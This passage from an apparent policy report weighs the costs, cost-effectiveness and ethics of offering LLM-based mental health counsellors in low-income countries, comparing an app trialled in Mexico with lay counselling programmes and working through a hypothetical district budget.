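### Adding advertising, reviewers and localisation

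The subscription price leaves out much of what a public service would have to pay for. The next table adds these items for the worked example and for a small service with 10,000 users a year. All the inputs except the subscription are illustrative:

- A click on an advertisement costs 20 US cents, and a new user takes 16 clicks, as in Mexico.
- A staff member costs US$6,000 a year, including overheads. The large service needs 111: the 86 counsellors and 9 supervisors for escalated users, and 16 people to review alarms and samples. The small one needs nine, five of them just to keep one reviewer on duty day and night.
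- Adapting the service to one language, testing it and getting it licensed costs US$300,000, spread over three years.

| Cost per user (US$) | 288,000 users a year | 10,000 users a year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription for six months | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Advertising | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Reviewers, counsellors and supervisors | 2.31 | 5.40 |
| Localisation, testing and licence | 0.35 | 10.00 |
| Total | 11.86 | 24.60 |
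| Cost per DALY, with a weight of 0.396 | 499 | 1,035 |
| Cost per DALY, with a weight of 0.26 | 760 | 1,577 |

The full cost is about twice the subscription for the large service and four times the subscription for the small one. Localisation adds US$10 per user at the small scale, so charities serving speakers of the same language should share that work. The table may count some safety checks twice, since Mindsurf's price presumably includes its own checks, but it leaves out phones and data. If a DALY is valued at GDP per head and the original weight is used, the benefit-cost ratio for the large service in Mexico would be about 28.

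Whether US$500 to US$760 per DALY is good value depends on what else the health budget could buy. Healey and colleagues used a limit of US$600 for Zimbabwe, half its annual income per head. *Cost-effectiveness of a technology-assisted peer-delivered perinatal mental health intervention in Pakistan* (Gibbs, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used US$191 for Pakistan, an estimate of what its health system spends to produce one more year of good health. Even the subscription alone, at US$252, is too expensive by the Pakistani standard.

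The app may also save money outside the health system. Women who had it missed 0.078 fewer days of work a week, or two days over six months. Angelucci and colleagues value those days at US$35 at the minimum wage, about three times the US$11.86 cost. But the estimate is uncertain, and the low end of its 95% confidence interval is under US$8. The gain would go to the women and their employers, so the ministry would still have to fund the app.

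The app encouraged extra visits to therapists, which are a further cost. Angelucci and colleagues put this cost at US$31 per woman over six months, assuming that a month of therapy costs US$100. Either the patient or the state has to pay it. In a country with hardly any therapists, the extra visits would lengthen queues.

### Lay counselling for comparison

Healey and colleagues estimate that the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe costs US$191 per year of disability avoided, which happens to equal Pakistan's limit. Most of the cost is fixed, at about US$170,000 a year, and each additional client adds only US$3.37. Like an app, the programme therefore has a low cost per person once enough people use it. It needs 3,413 clients a year, or ten per lay health worker, to meet the US$600 limit. Judging by these figures, it had about 12,000 clients in 2020, at roughly US$17 each.

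Treatment is cheap largely because the health workers earn 23 US cents an hour. At US$1 an hour, the cost would rise to about US$320 per year of disability avoided. The workers spend much of their time finding people to treat, as they do for an app. They do about seven hour-long assessments for each person who starts counselling.

Using the same disability weights, the Friendship Bench looks about four times better value than the large AI service, at US$191 against US$760. Most of the difference comes from the period each calculation covers. Healey and colleagues modelled two years of benefit from the Friendship Bench, allowing for relapses, while the Mexican calculation for the AI service stops at six months. If the AI service's effect lasted undiminished for two years, its figure would fall to about US$190, but nobody has followed its users for that long. The Friendship Bench figure also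 relies on the very large effect in its trial, although Healey and colleagues found that the programme would still be cost-effective with a much smaller one.

Angelucci and colleagues also compared programmes by the cost of improving one person's mental health by 0.1 SD for one month. The table gives some of their figures, plus the large AI service with its added costs.

| Programme | Cost per person (US$) | Months of follow-up | Cost of 0.1 SD for a month (US$) |
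|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf, subscription only | 6 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Mindsurf, with the added costs above | 11.86 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan, with volunteers | 8.88 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan, an earlier trial | 10 | 84 | 0.03 |
| Healthy Activity Program, India | 66 | 12 | 1.67 |
| Healthy Activity Program, India | 66 | 60 | 0.44 |
| Group therapy, Kenya | 36 | 3 | 3.24 |

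The Indian programme, in which lay counsellors treat severe depression, looks nearly four times cheaper after five years of follow-up than after one. The app's cost advantage over lay counselling may be partly because only some studies counted training and supervision. A lay-delivered psychotherapy programme in Kenya cost US$1,189 per person and had no effect on mental health after a year.

Donors sometimes compare counselling with giving people money. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities, estimates in *Psychotherapy* that a dollar given to the Friendship Bench improves well-being 6.4 times as much as a dollar given to GiveDirectly for cash transfers. No comparable estimate exists for an LLM counsellor, and GiveDirectly's pilot won't provide one unless it measures mental health.

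Software can also make lay counselling cheaper without replacing the counsellor. Gibbs and colleagues studied a version of Thinking Healthy, a WHO programme for depression around childbirth, in 70 village clusters in Pakistan. Local mothers without health training visited 487 women at home with a tablet. Animated characters on the tablet taught the CBT, while the visitor listened and encouraged the woman. Health workers gave the standard programme to 493 others. The women visited by local mothers did at least as well.

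Gibbs and colleagues estimate that in routine use the tablet version would cost US$24 per woman, compared with US$44 for the standard one. In the trial, the tablet version cost more, at US$69 against US$59. The US$24 estimate assumes that each visitor sees 40 women, which would require her to reach every depressed pregnant woman in an area of 1,000 people. Mindsurf's US$6 price also assumes a large number of users. For either kind of programme, a ministry should base its budget on what the programme spent last year and how many people it treated.

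## Whether AI may stand in for clinicians

A government that can afford an effective AI counsellor still has to decide whether it is fair to offer one to people who would see a clinician if they lived somewhere richer. The usual argument for offering one is that most people with depression or anxiety in poorer countries get no care, and an AI counsellor is on average better than no care. On this argument, withholding it until it matches a clinician leaves people ill whom it could have helped.

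Ethicists were debating this kind of choice before LLMs existed. *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (Persad and Emanuel, 2016) discusses two HIV drugs. Stavudine-based treatment cost about US$60 a year but could damage nerves, while tenofovir-based treatment was safer but cost about US$150. At the time, at most 15 million of the 35 million people with HIV were getting any treatment. For the price of treating two people with tenofovir, a health service could treat five with stavudine.

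They defend the cheaper drug because it does more good per dollar, reduces inequality, and helps the untreated, who are the worst off. It reduces inequality because the gap between a patient on a good drug and one on a worse drug is smaller than the gap between either of them and a patient with no drug. A longer version, *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (2017), describes a doctor who screens for cervical cancer with laboratory tests in Chicago, but in Botswana applies acetic acid and inspects the cervix by eye.

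In *Dilemmas in access to medicines*, Smith and Aloudat objected from the standpoint of humanitarian medicine, appealing partly to the duty not to harm patients. In a reply with the same title, Emanuel and Persad (2017) compared refusing to provide such drugs to refusing to operate on patients for fear of causing them pain.

Their conclusion applies only to effective treatments, even if they are not the most effective. Stavudine had been used in HIV patients for years, whereas the evidence for LLM counsellors in poorer countries comes mostly from one large trial in Mexico, and none comes from a low-income country. The argument for AI therefore depends on two premises, both more complicated than they look.

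### What people have when they have no clinician

Researchers who estimate the treatment gap count medicines and sessions with professionals. A woman who talks to her aunt, prays with her pastor and pays a traditional healer appears in their data as untreated. Some of this help is valuable and some is dangerous, but it is seldom the same as no help. In *Is chatbot therapy better than nothing where care is scarce?*, Briana Vecchione of Data & Society, an American research institute, told Herkewitz that people need to be careful about which other forms of care a chatbot displaces. Asked whether a chatbot is better than nothing, she answered "maybe", if people use it responsibly.

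In allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), Jean-Pierre Ndagijimana, a clinical psychologist in Kigali, describes mental health support as a set of layers. He thinks AI can provide information and help people find services, while friends and colleagues can provide peer support and professionals can assess and treat. Family support is part of every layer. He would judge AI partly by whether it strengthens people's ties to each other or leaves them more isolated.

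The Mexican trial offers some evidence on whether AI replaces human support. The control group kept their relatives, priests and general chatbots, so the app's benefit came on top of whatever help the women already had. Angelucci and colleagues also found that loneliness was 0.20 SD lower in the app group over the six months. Less depressed people may simply view their friendships more favourably, but the result is hard to reconcile with the fear that these women were replacing people with software. Six months is too short to show whether villagers would gradually stop visiting troubled neighbours.

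Lay counsellors complicate the argument that AI is better than nothing. Lilan and colleagues put the cost of the Shamiri programme in Kenyan schools at about US$7.48 per student, less than the US$11.86 per user estimated earlier for a large AI service. The two figures are not directly comparable, because adults are harder to gather in groups than students. But where a government could pay for lay counsellors and has chosen not to, care is absent because of its own budget decisions, and "better than nothing" is a low standard to hold the government to.

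### An average benefit and a few people harmed

Suppose that the AI service in the worked example does as well as the Mexican app, so that about 35,000 fewer of its 288,000 users have at least moderate depression. Suppose also that one user in 5,000, or about 58 people, attempts suicide because of something the software wrote. The average result would still be very good, and no trial of ordinary size would detect these attempts.

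The three patients in Ibadan whose suicidal thoughts worsened after exchanges with a chatbot show how this might happen. Lindo suggests that depression makes people quicker to see rejection in a clumsy reply, and that people with little experience of computers are more likely to treat the chatbot as a person who is rejecting them. If so, the harm would be greatest among the people governments want these services to reach.

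Doctors routinely accept some risk of harm in order to help patients. For example, they prescribe antidepressants to young adults although the drugs can increase suicidal thoughts in the first weeks, and they manage the risk by seeing the patient again soon. Surgery is a less helpful comparison, because the patient who suffers the pain also benefits, whereas an AI counsellor may help one user and harm another. But users don't know in advance whether they will be helped or harmed, so a well-informed person could reasonably accept a small risk of harm for a good chance of feeling better.

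Some of the people at risk can be identified in advance, though. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) reports that commercial therapy chatbots encouraged delusions and failed to recognise crises. Newer models do better, but Ndagijimana's rule that AI is less likely to help with more serious problems is still sensible. There is fairly good evidence that AI is better than no care for mild and moderate depression, if the service checks for danger. For psychosis, there is no good evidence for this and some evidence against it.

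How long people use a chatbot matters too. Nir Eisikovits, an American philosopher, said in GBH's *why a chatbot therapist could be worse than no therapist at all* (2024) that a chatbot is probably better than nothing in the short term, but that none of these interactions are short term. The Mexican women are a partial counterexample, since most of them stopped using the app within weeks and were still better off at six months. The Indian student described in Rahul Varma's *ChatGPT as Therapist* (2026), who talks to ChatGPT most nights before bed, is closer to the kind of user Eisikovits worries about. Nobody has run a trial long enough to show how people like her fare after several years.

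The argument's conclusion is also limited to two choices, AI now or a clinician later. Few critics ask that an AI counsellor match a clinician before anyone may use it. A ministry could instead require it to work better than what people in the area already have, which a local trial can test.

### Software for the poor and people for the rich

Twinkle Chandra and Moitrayee Das warn in *Rise of Digital Therapists* (FLAME University, 2025) that India could end up with "bots for the poor, therapists for the privileged". They report that therapy apps are free or cost 300 to 500 rupees a month, while a session with a therapist costs 800 to 5,000 rupees and insurance rarely pays. Eight sessions would cost at least 6,400 rupees, compared with at most 1,000 for two months of an app.

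One reply is that two tiers already exist, and people in the lower one get nothing. Persad and Emanuel's point about equality applies here, since giving therapists to a few more people and nothing to the rest would leave a wider gap than giving the rest an app. The lower tier also includes people who are not very poor. *Understanding the Mental and Physical Burdens of Physicians* reports that doctors in Bangladesh said they had no counselling themselves, and suggests chatbots as an affordable way to support them.

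The objection is much stronger if the second tier is permanent. *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, an experienced global health practitioner's response to Persad and Emanuel, concedes that cheaper treatment is sometimes right but argues that health programmes must keep improving, or "the good may become the enemy of the better".

Stavudine, the second-best HIV drug, was a temporary measure because factories learned to make the best one, tenofovir, cheaply. WHO recommended tenofovir in 2013, and by 2023 the Global Fund, a large buyer of HIV medicines for poorer countries, could get a combination containing it for under US$45 a year, less than stavudine-based treatment had cost. But a therapist's time does not get cheaper in this way, and tends to get more expensive as a country's wages rise. Without a deliberate decision to train and pay people, a second tier in counselling could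 last for decades.

The inequality could also end if AI counsellors become good enough that richer people choose them too, as some already do. The complaint would then be much weaker, provided that poor users got the same software as rich ones and not an older, cheaper model.

### Whether AI crowds out human care

A related fear is that ministers will treat a chatbot as a reason not to hire staff. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that cheap, always-available substitutes for human care shift responsibility from society to individuals and technology companies. A health minister would be under less pressure to open a clinic if a foreign charity had already reported 288,000 users. *Standards of Care in Global Health* (2017) points out that global health involves charities, drug companies and WHO as well as governments, so a minister can nearly always say that someone else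 is responsible.

Supporters cite the Mexican trial in response. In the control group, 15% of women had seen a psychologist or psychotherapist in the previous month, averaged over the three surveys. The share was 5.2 percentage points higher in the app group, an increase of 35%. The difference grew from about 3 points after one month to 5 after two and nearly 8 after six. The table shows how the difference varied with the women's distress at the start of the trial. The last column combines three questions, on whether a woman knew how to find a psychologist, knew how to make an appointment and had a professional's contact details.

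| Distress at the start | Increase in share who saw a therapist (percentage points) | Ease of reaching a therapist (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.9 (could be chance) | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Moderate | 6.5 | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Severe | 8.4 | 0.22 |

Angelucci and colleagues propose two mechanisms. First, the app may make therapy more useful, because a woman who sleeps better and has practised noticing her harsh thoughts may get more out of an hour with a psychologist. Second, the app may make therapy easier to reach. Finding a therapist, ringing up, explaining the problem to a stranger and turning up on time are all harder for someone who is very depressed, and she may be able to manage them if the app lifts her mood a little.

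Both mechanisms predict a larger increase among the more distressed women, so the pattern in the table does not distinguish between them. The ease of reaching a therapist did not differ clearly between the three groups. Reduced stigma probably isn't the main reason, because the women's own views of mental illness hardly changed and their impression of their neighbours' views improved only slightly. The agent may simply have told distressed women to see a professional, but the researchers did not read the conversations, so they can't check this. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app itself.

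The researchers estimate that the extra therapy accounted for at most 5% of the app's benefit to mental health. This suggests that the app could help without therapists, which is encouraging for countries that have few.

Studies in richer countries have found mixed effects on whether chatbot users seek treatment. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian trial with 60 participants in which 93% of the chatbot group entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of those on the waiting list. In Israel, students who used the chatbot Kai became less likely to say that they would seek therapy.

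None of these trials can show how an AI service affects a government's budget. The researchers in Mexico randomly assigned individual women who all lived under the same health ministry. If the ministry had responded to the app by closing clinics, both groups would have lost them, so comparing the groups would not have shown the effect. A company, not the state, provided the app, and the trial ended before a ministry could have passed a new budget. To find out whether AI crowds out public spending, researchers would have to compare staff posts, training places and mental health budgets over several years in similar provinces that adopt a service early or late.

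The increase in therapist visits may not carry over to poorer countries either. If the 288,000 users in the worked example responded as the Mexican women did, about 15,000 more of them would try to see a therapist each month. The country's 40 psychologists could deliver only about 3,300 sessions a month, even if they did nothing else. Most of the 15,000 would not find a therapist, and some would be worse off for having worked up the courage to look.

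*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) also cites supporters who argue that software could take on milder problems and leave clinicians more time for harder cases. How much time this frees depends on how much of it clinicians must spend on the software.

### Consent and private data

A user who accepts an AI counsellor's terms may have no other counsellor available. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), based on interviews with people who used general chatbots for support, describes a structurally unfair trade-off in which users accept the risks because they lack other help, while companies design the systems to hold their attention. It proposes holding companies accountable for those design choices and incentives, rather than for individual replies or the handling of crises.

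*A Conditional Companion* (2026) presents the opposing view. The researchers interviewed people with mental disorders who used LLMs, and judged their decision rational given how long they would wait for treatment. The users knew about the drawbacks. But the researchers interviewed only people who had chosen to use an LLM, so they could not learn why others had decided against it.

People can give meaningful consent even when they have only one option. A patient in a rural clinic that stocks one antibiotic can still understand it and agree to take it. Consent becomes doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to, or when whoever asks for it also controls the alternatives. It is therefore more doubtful when a ministry closes a counselling room and then offers a chatbot than when a charity brings one to a district without a counsellor. A charity that also gives people cash has to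 make sure they know that refusing the chatbot will not affect the cash.

There is also a practical reason to offer a choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports the finding in its title, and also that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. If the first result holds in poorer countries, a service that people feel pushed into may help them less than trials with willing volunteers suggest. The second result is a reason to monitor whether people who start with a chatbot because they have no choice later turn down a human counsellor.

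Users are less able to judge what a company will do with their data than any other part of an AI counselling service. Vecchione told Herkewitz that chatbots don't owe users the duty that therapists owe their patients, and that in many countries an AI therapy company could sell what users write to a health insurer. The data laws of countries such as Kenya and Brazil forbid much of this, but a poor user is unlikely to discover a violation or sue over one.

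People break confidences too. The Rwandans in GiveDirectly's pilot seem to have trusted its chatbot partly because it would not gossip, and someone in a small village may sensibly fear a neighbour more than a foreign company. But one leak from a company could expose every user's secrets, far more than a neighbour could reveal. Operators can largely answer the privacy objection by storing little data, keeping it in the country and accepting a contract that bans its use for advertising, lending or insurance.

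### Whose idea of illness

People in many countries understand distress as a matter of family conflict, debt, grief or religion, and an LLM trained mostly on English text may encourage them to see it as a disorder within themselves. A similar worry led Forane and colleagues to adapt CBT to the communal philosophy of Ubuntu in South Africa. Ndagijimana says that a Rwandan may describe a heavy stone inside, or a heart that has moved from its place, and that systems developed in other cultures may not understand these expressions. He adds that even a system that understood them would not necessarily help, because "Understanding you isn't the same as treating you".

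Clinicians can also impose foreign ideas, since most psychiatrists and psychologists in Africa and Asia learned from much the same textbooks as the models. A therapy's foreign origin isn't decisive either, because the Friendship Bench also began with a treatment from abroad.

Human counsellors each explain sadness slightly differently, and many grew up near the people they counsel, but one AI model may give the same explanation to a million people, and nobody in the village can argue with it. African researchers have begun to build alternatives. Masakhane, a network that creates language technology for African languages, produces data sets that developers can use instead of translated English. Ndagijimana also wants Africans to take a larger part in research and governance, so that local people decide what a counsellor should say about, for example, a quarrel between a wife and her mother-in-law.

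### Whether care needs a person

Mirza Jahanzeb Beg, an Indian psychologist who has written guidelines on the responsible use of AI in mental health research, argues in *Mental Health in the Age of AI* that no AI system can fully take on what it means to be present for another person. Nandini Chatterjee Singh, head of psychology at Ashoka University, makes a similar point in *The Future of Psychological Practice in the AI Age* about empathy that comes from lived experience.

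Clinical guidelines stress the bond between therapist and patient. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* argues that this bond requires someone with an identity and something at stake in the relationship, which an LLM lacks. Cavalera and colleagues add that a good therapist sometimes disagrees with a client to show that the client's view of the world is one of several, whereas chatbots tend to mirror whatever the client says.

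This objection contains two claims. The first is that treatment without a person does not work. The trials are evidence against this, at least for mild and moderate symptoms, although *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* argues that chatbots mostly bring short-term relief and help with coping, not deeper change. Books of CBT exercises also help some readers, even though those readers don't believe the book cares about them.

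The other claim is that people in distress deserve another person's attention whether or not it reduces their symptoms. Trials cannot refute this claim. Joy Adeboye, a Nigerian woman in Herkewitz's account, felt less alone after turning to a chatbot, but a supporter of this view would say that she was still alone. The claim is a good reason for a society to provide human counsellors, but a weak reason to take the chatbot away from her before human counsellors are available.

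Ndagijimana's position seems the best one. He accepts AI as a way into care but worries about it becoming a substitute for that care. Taiwo James Obindo of the Association of Psychiatrists in Nigeria told The World, in *In Nigeria, artificial intelligence is plugging the mental health care gap* (2026), that chatbots there have flaws, though his country has fewer than 300 psychiatrists for over 240 million people. In both countries, a chatbot can be a way into care only if there is care to refer people to. Rwanda has put clinical psychologists and mental health nurses in health centres, so a chatbot there has somewhere to send people, but in much of rural Nigeria it would not.

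An Indian clinician quoted by Business Standard says that machines, unlike humans, cannot take responsibility when something goes wrong. That is true of the software, but the organisation that runs it can take responsibility. An AI counsellor should also word its replies honestly and not, for example, tell a grieving man that it knows how he feels.

### A district with no psychologist and two nurses

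The disagreement is easier to judge for a specific district, such as one with 100,000 adults in the worked example's country. It has no psychologist and two nurses with some mental health training, which is about the national average for specialists. At national rates, 8,000 of the adults have depression or anxiety, and the government aims to treat 2,400 of them. If each nurse spends half her time on counselling, they can deliver about 1,000 sessions a year, enough for 125 people.

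The ministry proposes an AI counsellor for 1,440 people with mild or moderate symptoms. Based on the Mexican figures, about 170 fewer of them would have at least moderate depression. But one user in ten would need three sessions with a person, a total of 432 sessions that only the nurses can provide. The nurses would have 568 sessions left, enough to counsel 71 people instead of 125. Without any minister deciding to cut counselling, the service would have taken it away from 54 people who are probably more ill than most of its users.

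Hiring one lay counsellor would prevent it. She could take the 432 sessions, except for emergencies, and still have time to treat another 71 people. At US$6,000 a year, she would add about a third to the cost of the AI service, which is about US$17,000 for 1,440 users.

An opponent of substitution could accept the AI in this district on these conditions:

| Objection | What would answer it here |
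|---|---|
| A lasting second tier | A funded post for a psychologist or clinical supervisor, with a date by which the ministry must fill it |
| Less spending on staff | The nurses keep their counselling hours, and the ministry hires the lay counsellor before the AI opens |
| Consent without a choice | Anyone who refuses the AI can join the lay counsellor's waiting list or a group, at no cost |
| Data from poor users | A contract that bans selling the data or using it for any other purpose |
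| Foreign ideas of illness | Local counsellors, clergy and healers review test conversations, and the AI does not discourage users from seeking their help |
| Care needs a person | Someone phones each user at least once, and people with psychosis or suicidal intent go straight to the nurses |

Supporters should accept conditions too, since their case rests on AI doing more good than the alternatives. They should drop the plan if a trial in similar districts shows that the service does no better than a free general chatbot, or if more users come to harm than the operator agreed to tolerate before launch. They should also compare the service with hiring lay counsellors for the same money. US$17,000 would pay for nearly three, who could treat about 350 people individually or 3,500 in groups of ten. If adults in the district would come to groups, and a supervisor elsewhere could support the counsellors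 by phone, groups would reach more people than the AI. If people live too far apart to meet, or would not talk in front of neighbours, the case for the AI is stronger.

The ministry should also count the AI's users separately from people who have seen a counsellor. If it reported both groups as treated, the district's coverage would appear to rise from about 2% of people with depression or anxiety to nearly 20%, and the psychologist would probably be moved elsewhere in the next budget.

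If the ministry breaks its promise and the psychologist's post is still empty after three years, closing the AI service would punish the patients. Persad and Emanuel call it manipulative to deny people treatment as a way to push drug companies into lowering their prices, and denying it to push a ministry into hiring is manipulative too. A donor could avoid the problem by paying for the AI and the lay counsellor's wages in a single grant, so that the ministry cannot take the software without the counsellor.
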